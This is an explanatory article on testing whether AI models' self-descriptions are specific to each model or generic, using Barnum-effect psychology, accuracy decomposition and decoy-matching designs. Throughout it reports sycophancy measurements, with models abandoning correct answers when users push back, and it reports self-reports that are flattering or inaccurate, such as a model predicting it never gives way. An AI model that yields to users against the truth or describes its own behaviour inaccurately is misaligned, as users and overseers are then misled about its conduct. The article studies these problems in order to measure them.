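# Testing whether AI systems' self-descriptions are specific to the system rather than generic

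## What it means for a self-description to be specific

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The program can then continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. If a user types in a question, it may respond with five more, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. In post-training, developers turn the program into an assistant. They train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. Then, in a step called preference tuning, they train it on pairs of answers, pushing it towards whichever answer people (or other models standing in for people) preferred. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini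 all run on models of roughly this kind.

Such an assistant will also answer questions about itself. If a user asks whether it would drop a correct answer because someone objected, it will usually produce a fluent paragraph about valuing honesty and staying open to correction. That paragraph is a self-description, or self-report, which is anything a model says about its own traits or how it would behave. Self-descriptions can also be ratings from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire or forecasts such as "in about 20% of cases". The fluency of a self-description is not evidence that it is accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that pretraining data includes plenty of text about how AI assistants behave, but neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

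Developers still have a practical reason to ask a model how it would behave, because testing its behaviour takes much more work. The standard method is to put the model in a situation many times and count what it does. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the model plays an airline's booking agent. It has a policy of about 1,300 words to follow and tools that can change a reservation database, while a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. Each task takes eight episodes of up to 40 steps, whereas asking the model what it would do takes one question. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats self-reports as quick probes that might replace long batteries of behavioural tests, provided someone first works out when they predict behaviour. Self-reports could also cover settings that can't be tested, since nobody can stage every long interaction among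 several parties that a deployed model will meet.

### Accurate and generic

A self-description is accurate to the degree that it fits the measured behaviour of the model it describes. It is specific to the degree that it fits that model better than it fits comparable others. A generic description fits most systems of the same kind about equally well. "I try to be helpful, though I sometimes make mistakes" is accurate for nearly every assistant on the market and specific to none of them. (It resembles what psychologists call a Barnum statement, a vague and usually flattering sentence that most people accept as true of themselves.)

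To measure either property, researchers need both predicted and measured rates of a behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, test sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user against the truth. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. They do this separately for 57 academic subjects, with 20 questions each. Each subject is one condition, meaning a situation or group of test items in which researchers measure the rate of a behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar then ask for a prediction of the rate in every condition and compare the predicted rates with the measured ones.

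In an invented example of what can go wrong, two models, A and B, each face four situations in which a user pushes back. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gives way, followed by two self-reports that model A might offer.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Correlation with A | Correlation with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, measured | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | | |
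| Model B, measured | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | | |
| Self-report "10, 30, 50, 70" | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Self-report "20, 20, 40, 80" | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Correlation measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 when there is no such relation, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The calculation first subtracts each list's average from its entries. The self-report "10, 30, 50, 70" has an average of 40, so its entries become −30, −10, +10 and +30. Model A's rates also average 40 and become −20, −20, 0 and +40. Multiplying these pair by pair gives 600, 200, 0 and 1,200, which add up to 2,000. This total is then divided by a measure of how spread out the two lists are, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The sums of the squared differences from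 the average are 2,000 and 2,400, and the divisor is the square root of their product, about 2,191. The result is 0.91.

The self-report fits model B as well as it fits model A. The same sum for B also comes to 2,000, and B's rates are exactly as spread out as A's, so the correlation is again 0.91. The self-report is also off by 10 points in every situation for both models, because "10, 30, 50, 70" is the average of A and B in each situation. Anyone who knew how these assistants behave on the whole could have written it without having heard of A, so someone who had measured only A would be wrong to conclude from the 0.91 that A has a good grasp of its own conduct.

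The self-report "20, 20, 40, 80", by contrast, matches A perfectly and B only at 0.67, and that gap makes it specific. The 0.67 is still fairly high because A and B resemble each other, so any true description of A will fit B to some extent. A's distinguishing features show up only after subtracting the average of the two models, which leaves +10, −10, −10 and +10 for A and the same numbers with opposite signs for B. The same subtraction leaves four zeros for the generic self-report.

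Specificity does not guarantee accuracy either. Suppose A had answered "60, 20, 20, 60". That answer correlates at 0.41 with A and −0.41 with B. It is far less accurate than the generic answer, yet its gap of 0.82 is wider than the perfect self-report's gap of 0.33. A specificity score therefore means little without the accuracy score.

How specific an accurate self-description can be depends on the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam performance is specific to the individual model, since most models score lower on the same subjects. The share reaches about 97% on their tests of whether an agent sticks to a policy. An accurate self-description of exam performance is therefore almost certain to be generic, and this is not a serious flaw.

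Psychologists met the same problem in the early 1950s, when researchers commonly measured "empathy" by having a judge fill in a questionnaire as another person would, then scoring how well the answers matched that person's own. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed algebraically that such a score combines several components, including stereotype accuracy, which is knowing how people in general answer each item, and differential accuracy, which is knowing how individuals differ on it. A judge can have high stereotype accuracy without any differential accuracy.

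*The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* (Ibrahim, Brill and colleagues, 2023) compared 155 people's self-ratings with ratings of them by their mothers and by a friend. Agreement with the self-ratings was 0.47 for mothers and 0.41 for friends, but fell to 0.29 and 0.23 once the researchers removed the average profile. A good part of what looked like knowledge of a particular person was knowledge of what people are like in general, though a fair amount of specific knowledge remained.

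Cronbach also concluded that a judge with poor information about individuals does better to treat them as nearly alike, because bold distinctions based on weak evidence add error. He cited evidence that judges predict a stranger's answers better when they describe the typical member of the stranger's group than when they try to describe the stranger. A predictor that knows little about its subject can therefore be most accurate when it gives a generic answer, which is one reason accuracy alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

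### Across situations and across models

People often confuse whether a model knows in which situations it misbehaves more with whether it knows that it misbehaves more than its peers. ("Knows" here means only that its answers match the measurements.) The worked example could cover only the first question, because A and B both give way in 40% of cases overall and differ only in the situations where they do so.

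Suppose a third model, C, gives way in 60, 40, 80 and 100% of cases in four situations, an average of 70%. Asked about itself, C answers "20, 0, 40, 60". Every figure is 40 points too low, but correlation ignores a constant shift, so the self-report scores a perfect 1.00 across situations. Its average, however, is 30%, which is lower than the true figure for A or B, so the model that gives way most often has described itself as the one that gives way least. If C instead answers "70% everywhere" while A and B each answer "40% everywhere", the answers compare the models perfectly but don't show in which situations each model gives way more often. Blandfort and Pawar score such flat answers as zero. They encountered this in practice when Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way in 0% of cases in every subject.

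Published studies differ in which of the two questions they address, so their figures are not interchangeable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models with one another. He gave each model a 300-item questionnaire 30 times and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. Across the 25 models, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings averaged 0.09 over five traits, although the human raters agreed with a panel of AI judges at 0.51. One trait was guardedness, roughly the readiness to refuse doubtful requests. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral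 Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also covered 25 models, on four personality traits, and found that self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour.

None of this shows whether Maverick could identify the topics on which it is most guarded. Blandfort and Pawar's figures are relevant to that kind of question, and plain self-reports did badly there too, with an average correlation of 0.04 across situations. Self-reports could have done well on one of these questions and badly on the other.

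Generic descriptions also affect the two comparisons differently. If all 25 models gave the same stock answer about their guardedness, their self-ratings would not vary, and nothing could correlate with them. A stock answer therefore can't earn a good score in a comparison across models. It can in a comparison across situations, as the 0.91 showed, so a researcher who uses one has to add a control for stock answers. Research on judging people describes the same asymmetry in other terms. In *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, Jaksic and Schlegel (2020) distinguish trait accuracy, which is telling several people apart on one trait, from profile accuracy, which is telling one person's stronger traits from the weaker ones. They note that a judge can reach high profile accuracy by giving everyone the typical profile.

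*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) uses self-ratings and informants' ratings of 4,115 people to show that mean agreement across people and mean agreement across traits become identical if researchers set every trait and every person to the same average and spread. Any difference between the two measures therefore comes from the averages and spreads that this step removes. For language models, these reflect knowledge of the typical assistant, along with any tendency to give figures that are too low throughout.

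### What a specific description would be worth

Suppose a company must choose between models A and B for a service that advises customers, and has only their self-descriptions to go on. If both models answer "10, 30, 50, 70", the company learns that situation 4 needs a safeguard whichever model it picks, but not which model to pick. Accurate and specific descriptions would let it choose, because they would show that A gives way 20 points less often than B in situations 2 and 3 and 20 points more often in situations 1 and 4. The better model is the one that gives way less often in the situations the service will mostly encounter.

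A generic description is riskier for a model that is unlike its peers, because it is wrong where the model differs from them and so gives a deployer no warning of an unusual fault. The deployer could also get most of what it offers elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar suggest measuring a closely related model instead, and they advise against taking a statement such as "I would not" as reassurance. Even a specific description need not show privileged access, which is information about itself that a model has and an equally informed outsider lacks, since anyone with A's test results could have written "20, 20, 40, 80".

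Researchers can check whether a self-description is specific only where they can measure the system's behaviour, so a deployer has to assume that what held there carries over to untested situations. In some tests, judges try to pick a model's real description out from decoys, which describe other systems or no system in particular. In others, researchers check the model's answers against the behaviour of other models or ask it the same question about AI assistants in general. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) gave one model's self-description to a different model as instructions and measured whether the second model made the same choices, a test that even an accurate description can fail.

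## Why generic and flattering descriptions seem accurate

All of these tests compare a self-description with something else, because people who see only one description are easily satisfied with it. The classic demonstration took place in an introductory psychology class taught by Bertram Forer, a clinical psychologist in Los Angeles. Forer had told his students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test that covers such things as hobbies, reading, job duties and secret ambitions, and they asked to take it. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports that 39 students filled in the form and that a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

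All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. The statements included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", "Security is one of your major goals in life" and "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic". He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw a neighbour's copy. Before any discussion, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch captured their own. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

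Forer published the distribution of the ratings but not their average. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, which gives a mean of 4.26. Their ratings of the test itself averaged slightly higher, at 4.31. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar in their sketch, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

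The students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, while only 12 accepted the line about unrealistic aspirations. Their opinion of the test was not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

Forer argued that the statements seemed accurate because they were "universally valid". Every vertebrate has two eyes, so having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and people differ in how much. A sketch that mentions self-criticism without giving an amount, or a comparison with other people, omits the information that could make it specific.

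Meehl (1956) gave the effect its usual name, the "Barnum effect", in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*. His colleague Donald Paterson had been describing certain psychological reports as personality description in the manner of the showman P. T. Barnum. Meehl proposed the term for clinical procedures that seem to succeed because their descriptions are trivial. He remarked that saying a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others is not very illuminating. He also warned of a less obvious danger, that a report can contain a specific and possibly wrong claim hidden among statements that are safe for almost any patient.

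Meehl used arithmetic to show how hard it is to be more accurate than a blanket statement. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are psychotic, and a test detects 85% of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 psychotic patients and wrongly flags 135 others, which makes 150 errors. A psychologist who ignores the test and calls every patient non-psychotic makes only 100 errors, but finds none of the patients who need treatment.

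### What makes people accept a description

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed about 35 years of follow-up experiments. Most of these repeated Forer's procedure with one change.

Favourable content raised acceptance in nearly all the studies that varied it. An early hint came from Norman Sundberg's 1955 study, in which judges counted five favourable statements for every unfavourable one in the descriptions that subjects accepted most readily, against two to one in those they accepted least. But making a description less flattering usually also makes it true of fewer people. "People dislike you" is less pleasant to read than "people like you", and it also fits fewer people. Forer's data suggest that how many people a statement fits matters apart from how flattering it is. His students most often accepted the statements about self-criticism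 and doubts about past decisions, with 38 acceptances each. Only 23 accepted the more complimentary statement about having a great deal of unused capacity.

People also rate a sketch as more accurate if they think somebody wrote it for them. In a 1972 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, Snyder and Larson gave everyone the same kind of general sketch. They told some subjects that it came from their own results and others that it was generally true of people, and the first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same effect. Two others found no significant difference, although their results mostly leaned the same way.

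The authority of the source matters less than is commonly thought. Subjects gave a sketch an average rating of 4.38 when it came from a psychologist and 4.05 when it came from an inexperienced student, which the researchers did not count as a real difference. In another study, a clinical psychologist and a graduate student both received 4.6. A satirical personality test received 3.84, compared with 4.06 for a valid one. Dickson and Kelly conclude that status matters mainly for unfavourable descriptions, which people accept more readily from someone important.

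### Why agreement is weak evidence

People accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit them and because they have nothing to compare the statements with. Dickson and Kelly reject gullibility as a full explanation for why Forer's students accepted theirs. A student who says she is sometimes critical of herself is probably right, but she or the psychologist would be wrong to treat her agreement as evidence that the test revealed something about her.

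Forer's figures show that agreeing with a description is evidence that it is personal only to the extent that other people would have disagreed with it. Suppose a student thinks her sketch is equally likely to be based on her own answers or to be a stock text, and suppose, generously, that she would accept anything based on her answers. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted the stock line about self-criticism, so accepting it should raise her confidence that the sketch is personal from 50% to just 50.6%. Only 12 accepted the line about unrealistic aspirations, so accepting that one should raise her confidence from 50% to 76%.

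*The Barnum Effect*, a teaching page from Cal State Fullerton, concludes that "Self-validation is no validation". Self-validation is also unreliable because a description can change the self-image against which people judge it. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly cite, subjects read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance. Those who read that they were dominant later rated themselves as more dominant on a personality questionnaire.

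One remedy is to ask about uniqueness directly. In 1984, Harris and Greene had students rate the accuracy and individuality of three kinds of feedback: a Barnum sketch, real results from a personality test, and the same results reversed. The students rated the Barnum sketch the most accurate and the least individual. So people can see that a description is generic when asked, but they don't reliably notice it otherwise. In several other experiments, subjects rated a general sketch, presented as their own, as truer of themselves than of people in general.

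A more reliable remedy is to make people choose between descriptions. Sundberg gave subjects a fake description and a real one based on their answers to a long clinical questionnaire. Women tended to prefer the fake, though men did not. The fake may well have been more accurate, because a real description makes specific claims, some of them wrong, while a well-made generic (Barnum) description contains almost no errors. Comparing specific with generic text can therefore put the specific text at a disadvantage. It is fairer to use decoys of the same kind as the real description, such as other people's real results.

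### Carlson's test of astrologers

Carlson (1983), in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, used decoys of this kind in a study that *Nature* published in 1985. Volunteers took the California Personality Inventory, which has 480 true-or-false questions and gives a profile of scores on 18 scales. Each astrologer then received a volunteer's natal chart, a diagram of the sun, moon and planets at the moment of birth, and three personality profiles, one from the same volunteer and two from others picked at random. An astrologer who guessed would choose correctly a third of the time. The astrologers who advised Carlson on the design predicted that their colleagues would choose correctly at least half the time. Code numbers replaced the volunteers' names, and a colleague of Carlson's kept the key, so neither the astrologers nor Carlson knew whose data they were handling.

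The astrologers chose correctly for 40 of 116 charts, or 34%. If their true rate had been one half, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. They were no more often right about the profiles they rated as a close fit.

Carlson also asked volunteers to pick their own personality profile from three, and 45% succeeded, compared with the third expected from guessing. A control group saw the same sets of profiles, none of which was their own, and picked the same "correct" profile 42% of the time. Carlson had included this group partly because some descriptions might be more appealing than others. With only 56 and 50 people in the two groups, both figures could be due to chance, but without the control group the 45% might have been mistaken for self-recognition. The volunteers had also failed to recognise what astrologers wrote about them. Carlson drew no conclusion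 from this, because people who can't recognise their own test results are poor judges of anyone's description of them.

In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, Ertel (2009) criticizes the study because random decoys may resemble the real profile so closely that even a well-informed judge has to guess. One astrologer withdrew for this reason after seeing her materials. Ertel would have preferred more trials, each with a choice between only two profiles. He also recounted the results, treating a first or second choice as a hit. The astrologers scored 86 hits, compared with about 77 expected from guessing, and chance alone would produce a score that high roughly one time in twenty.

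Ertel's recount is reasonable, since Carlson had planned to combine the first and second choices but never reported the combined figure. However, it gives little support to astrology, as Ertel accepts. Almost all the correct choices above chance were second choices, and the astrologers had predicted success on their first choices, where they got 40 right compared with about 39 expected from guessing. Ertel's objection to the decoys is more serious, because a score at chance can mean either that the judge knows nothing or that the options are too alike for knowledge to help.

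A matching test needs to include some material that judges can tell apart. Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?* describes a later version with two options and 52 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a real and a fake astrology chart, and a real and a fake summary of personality scores. They did no better than guessing on the charts, but about 80% picked out their own personality scores, where guessing would give 50%. Because the volunteers could recognise their scores, their failure to recognise their charts is much better evidence against the charts than it would be alone.

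### Normative and distinctive accuracy

A researcher who has numerical ratings can calculate generic and specific accuracy separately. Besides stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, Cronbach isolated two other components. One measures whether a judge's ratings are too high or too low overall, and the other measures whether the judge knows which people score higher overall than others. The psychologists R. Michael Furr and Jeremy Biesanz later developed methods for analyzing a single person's profile. These methods separate normative accuracy, or how well a description fits the average person, from distinctive accuracy, or how well it fits the ways this person differs from the average.

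In the invented example below, two people rate Ruth's traits on a scale from 1 to 7. One is a friend, and the other is a flatterer who has never met her and rates good traits high and bad traits low.

| | Kind | Reliable | Moody | Dishonest | Correlation with Ruth | Correlation after subtracting the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Ruth | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | | |
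| Flatterer's description | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Friend's description | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The flatterer does nearly as well as the friend on the ordinary correlation. Subtracting the average person's row from each row changes that. Ruth's row becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, since she is less kind, more reliable, moodier and less dishonest than most people. The flatterer's row becomes +1, +1, −1, −1, which is uncorrelated with hers. The friend's becomes −1, +1, 0, 0, because the friend noticed only two of the four ways Ruth differs from the average person.

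Biesanz's method estimates both kinds of accuracy at once, by fitting this equation to the ratings:

rating = constant + *d* × (Ruth's score − average score) + *n* × average score

Here *d* measures distinctive accuracy and *n* measures normative accuracy. A perfect description scores 1 on both. The friend gets a *d* of 0.5 and an *n* of 0.9, while the flatterer gets 0 and 1.6. An *n* above 1 means the flatterer has exaggerated the average profile, making good traits stronger and bad ones weaker than they are in most people.

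The flatterer does well on the ordinary correlation because the average profile is also desirable. Most people are kind more often than cruel, and honest more often than not. The averages also usually come from people's ratings of themselves and their friends, which tend to be generous. A judge who knows only which traits are desirable can therefore reproduce the average profile quite closely, so high normative accuracy might come from an understanding of people in general or from just goodwill.

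Subtracting the average doesn't remove all flattery. If Ruth had been exceptionally admirable, with scores of 7, 6, 2 and 1, the flatterer's description would have been perfect on every measure, by luck. The flattery would have shown only in a description of someone less admirable, so a researcher needs many subjects, including some with real faults. The subtraction also discards accurate knowledge that applies to most people. A friend who correctly reports that Ruth is more kind than dishonest gets no distinctive credit, because most people are.

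### From people to language models

Forer's students judged descriptions of themselves that someone else had written. When a language model describes itself, the model writes the generic description and the reader may be misled by it.

The base-rate problem and Meehl's warning about mixed reports apply equally to AI self-descriptions. If a model makes four statements that would fit almost any model, then adds that it rarely gives in to users on medical questions, the truth of the first four is no evidence for the fifth, though it may make the fifth easier to believe.

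Flattery works differently when a model describes itself, because the reader is not the one being complimented. Forer's students were reading about themselves and had reason to like a compliment. A model's account of its own honesty can instead acquire a favourable slant during preference tuning, before anyone reads it. We can't tell from the Barnum experiments how readily people believe such an account, because the subjects judged descriptions of themselves. For the same reason, it is only a guess that "I" makes a generic statement seem more personal, as the "for you" label did.

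Flattery and accuracy are hard to separate in models too. Developers train most assistants to be helpful and honest, so the average assistant may well have desirable traits, just as the average person does. In that case, a model's description of a good assistant will seem to show self-knowledge unless the comparison includes some systems that behave badly.

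## Matching descriptions to systems among decoys

Researchers can test a model's self-description much as Carlson tested astrologers. In a forced-choice matching test, a judge looks at samples of one system's behaviour and must pick that system's description from several options. The judge can't call every description fairly accurate, as Forer's students could, because choosing one means rejecting the others.

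The researchers first ask several models to describe themselves, with the same question and length limit for all. The wording of the question affects how much the answers differ. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) asked models for five adjectives about their own state. After a prompt designed to induce self-referential processing, models from different companies gave very similar lists. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, both chose "recursive" and "present". The lists varied more after control prompts. If all the descriptions came from the self-referential prompt, a judge would have little basis for telling the models apart. If they came from different prompts, the judge might identify the prompt instead of the model.

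Next, the researchers remove the names of models and their makers, because a name can reveal the answer or mislead the judge. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models claimed to be a different model in response to at least one prompt. Names also affect language models used as judges. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave word-association tasks to four widely used models, which overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives over those of competitors.

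The researchers then choose decoys and show the judge how one system behaved on a set of tasks. Every system must do the same tasks, or the topic might reveal which is which. The judge must also not know which system produced the behaviour. The order of the options should vary from trial to trial because many judges favour a particular position. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus strongly preferred the last answer in a list and Llama 3 8B the first.

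### Comparing the score with chance

With two options per trial, a judge who guesses should get about 20 of 40 trials right. The probability of getting at least 26 right by guessing is about 0.04. This is a one-sided p-value because it leaves out equally extreme low scores. For a score of 25, the p-value is about 0.08, so 26 is the lowest score with a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Four options lower the chance rate to 25%, or 10 correct choices in 40. The judge then needs 16, because 15 gives a p-value just above 0.05. More options also make the same amount of knowledge easier to detect. If a judge recognises the right description in 30% of trials and guesses in the rest, the judge should be right in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% of trials with two options, which is 26 of 40. With four, the figure is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%, which is 19 of 40, and guessing would produce a score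 that high less than twice in a thousand attempts. But comparing four texts is harder than comparing two. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro had no favourite position when it chose between two answers, but strongly favoured the last position when it had three or five.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Reusing descriptions breaks this assumption. Suppose researchers use each of four pairs of descriptions in ten trials, always with behaviour from the same member of the pair. A judge who ignores the behaviour and always picks the description that sounds better will get all ten trials for a pair right or all ten wrong. The 40 trials are then equivalent to only four coin tosses. Such a judge has a 31% chance of scoring 30 or more, although the calculation for independent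 trials gives about 0.1%.

The researchers can fix part of this problem by showing each pair of descriptions equally often with behaviour from each of the two systems described. A judge who always picks the better-sounding description is then right exactly half the time. The researchers can also compute the p-value by reassigning the descriptions to the systems in every possible way and finding the share of assignments that agree with the judge's choices at least as well as the true one does. With four systems there are only 24 possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, however many trials they run. Six systems give 720, so adding systems strengthens the evidence more than adding trials does.

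### What each decoy rules out

The significance of a correct choice depends on which descriptions the judge rejected. For example, when users push back, the invented model A from the first section gives way in 20, 20, 40 and 80% of cases across four situations, and the invented model B in 0, 40, 60 and 60%. Suppose the judge sees these rates and picks the description with the smallest error, summed over the four situations.

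| Description | Total error for A | Total error for B |
|---|---|---|
| "10, 30, 50, 70" (generic) | 40 | 40 |
| "20, 20, 40, 80" (accurate for A) | 0 | 80 |
| "0, 40, 60, 60" (accurate for B) | 80 | 0 |
| "60, 20, 20, 60" (bold and partly wrong about A) | 80 | 120 |
| "90, 90, 90, 90" (unusual) | 200 | 200 |

The obvious decoy is another real model's self-description. It has the right subject, length and tone, and if it is as generic as the description being tested, the judge can only guess. But it can also make a generic description look specific. Suppose model A gives a generic self-report and model B gives an accurate one. The judge correctly matches A's behaviour to A's report, which has an error of 40 compared with 80 for B's report, and correctly matches B's behaviour to B's report. The score is perfect even though A's report fits both models equally well, because B's report fits A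 worse.

A description of AI assistants in general is a harder decoy. In this example it would be "10, 30, 50, 70", the same as A's generic self-report, so the judge could only guess between them. The accurate report would easily beat this decoy, but the bold report would lose to it, 80 against 40, even though the bold report fits A better than B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude from nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour are mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general, so many real self-descriptions would probably do poorly against this decoy.

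A Barnum text, such as "It has strengths that users do not always notice", is even vaguer, and a real description may lose to it, as in Sundberg's experiment. If the real description wins, the judge was at least looking for more than vague praise. But the real description may still be generic. For example, the statement that a model backs down more often on matters of taste than on arithmetic is informative, but it may be true of nearly every assistant.

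Unusual or unflattering decoys are the easiest to beat. The generic report beats "90, 90, 90, 90" by 40 to 200, whether the judge is looking at A or B. The same thing happens with written descriptions, such as "It tries to be helpful, though it sometimes makes mistakes" and "It invents sources and insults users who correct it." A judge reading transcripts from almost any commercial assistant will choose the first, and could be correct 40 times out of 40 even though the description isn't specific to the system. Researchers can detect this by keeping the two descriptions and replacing the transcripts with a different assistant's. If the judge picks the same description as often as before, the choice didn't depend on which assistant produced the transcripts.

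A less flattering text is a useful decoy if researchers choose the pairs so that the real description is the more flattering one in only half the trials. A judge who just picks the more flattering description then does no better than chance overall. But honest descriptions of a system's faults may be hard to find if the systems write the descriptions themselves.

### Report Cards

*Report Cards* (2024) brought this kind of matching to language models. An evaluator model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a card about each model from that model's answers to 40 questions, so the cards are not self-descriptions. The evaluator read eight answers at a time and revised the card after each batch, listing strengths and weaknesses under at most 12 headings.

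To test whether the cards were specific, the researchers gave another model, the guesser, two models' cards and both models' answers to the same few questions. The guesser had to match each card to its set of answers, so random guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers ran each comparison with the cards in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward the first or second card.

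On four subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the guesser was right 69% of the time with cards that averaged 899 words. It was right 61% of the time when given 1,694 words of examples of the models' previous answers instead. The cards therefore held more identifying information in about half as many words. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when the guesser saw both models' cards than when it saw only one.

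The choice of guesser made a larger difference. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored between 43% and 49% depending on the subject, which is no better than chance. Under the same conditions, Llama 3 70B scored between 63% and 73%, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B scored between 70% and 84%. A researcher who had tried only the small model might have concluded that the cards were generic.

A high score can also be misleading. The researchers included a baseline that never reads the cards and always attributes the better answers to the stronger model overall. It did nearly as well as the cards on the exam questions, and pairs of models with a larger gap in exam accuracy were easier to tell apart. Much of the cards' success on these questions may therefore have come from conveying which model was better, rather than how each model reasons or where it goes wrong. A matching test of self-descriptions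 would need the same baseline, because a strong model that describes itself as highly capable could be matched correctly on that claim alone.

The example answers helped the guesser more than the cards did where writing style revealed which model was answering, so the researchers also ran a control for style. GPT-4 Turbo reworded the exam answers while keeping their content. For questions about risky tendencies, the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the letter of the chosen option. For example, when one question asked the model to agree to stop helping people who mention veganism, Llama 3 8B hesitated for several sentences before agreeing, and the researchers kept only "(A)". The cards still helped the guesser when it saw reworded exam answers. The cards' own style could not have helped much, since the same evaluator wrote them all.

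No study published by October 2026 appears to have had a judge match models' self-descriptions to their behaviour. In the closest result, Babu and colleagues found that changes in a reader model's choices pointed to a description's true author in 46 of 96 cases, compared with 48 expected from guessing. A study could easily replace the cards in *Report Cards* with self-descriptions, but each model would then have written both the description and the answers, and the judge might match them by style.

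### Style can reveal the author

The main confound in a matching test of self-descriptions is that a judge can recognize a system by its writing style, whether or not the description is true. For example, a chart in Scientific American, based on Karolina Rudnicka's data, shows that Gemini tends to write "high blood sugar" where ChatGPT tends to write "blood glucose levels". A judge who had noticed such habits could match a self-description to its author even if every claim in it were false.

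Software can identify models from these habits with high accuracy. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected responses to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on new ones. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Different sizes of the same model were harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen 2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

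Sun and colleagues then altered the responses to find out which features identified each model. After they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a classifier trained on the result was still right 88.9% of the time. Shuffled words don't describe anything, so this accuracy can't depend on whether what the models wrote was true. Much of it came from how often each model used particular words. When the letters were shuffled as well, accuracy fell to 39.1%. Accuracy was around 50% when the classifier used only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each response.

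Rewording doesn't remove all the clues to which model wrote a response. When another model rephrased or translated the responses, the classifier still scored over 90%, and it stayed well above chance even on summaries. Some of the differences between the models must therefore lie in what they mention. A judge who reads a few descriptions lacks the classifier's thousands of training examples and will probably pick up much less, but researchers can't assume that paraphrasing makes the descriptions anonymous.

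Very short self-descriptions have the same problem. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described themselves in 1, 3, 5 or 10 words, twenty times for each version of the question, and their word choices differed by maker. Anthropic's models favoured "helpful", "curious", "honest" and "thoughtful". OpenAI's favoured "helpful", "concise", "adaptable" and "reliable", and Google's favoured "versatile", "helpful", "analytical" and "digital". Adding "as an AI" to the question produced more words about being an AI, and the size of the increase also varied by maker.

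Anyone who knew these habits could often match a list to its maker. But the lists alone can't show whether Anthropic's models are more curious than Google's or have only learned to use the word. For example, the word "concise" helps to identify an OpenAI model, yet Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to give detailed, in-depth explanations and that Claude was more concise and direct. The two findings concern different generations of models, so the newer OpenAI models may really be concise, but confirming that would require measuring their answers.

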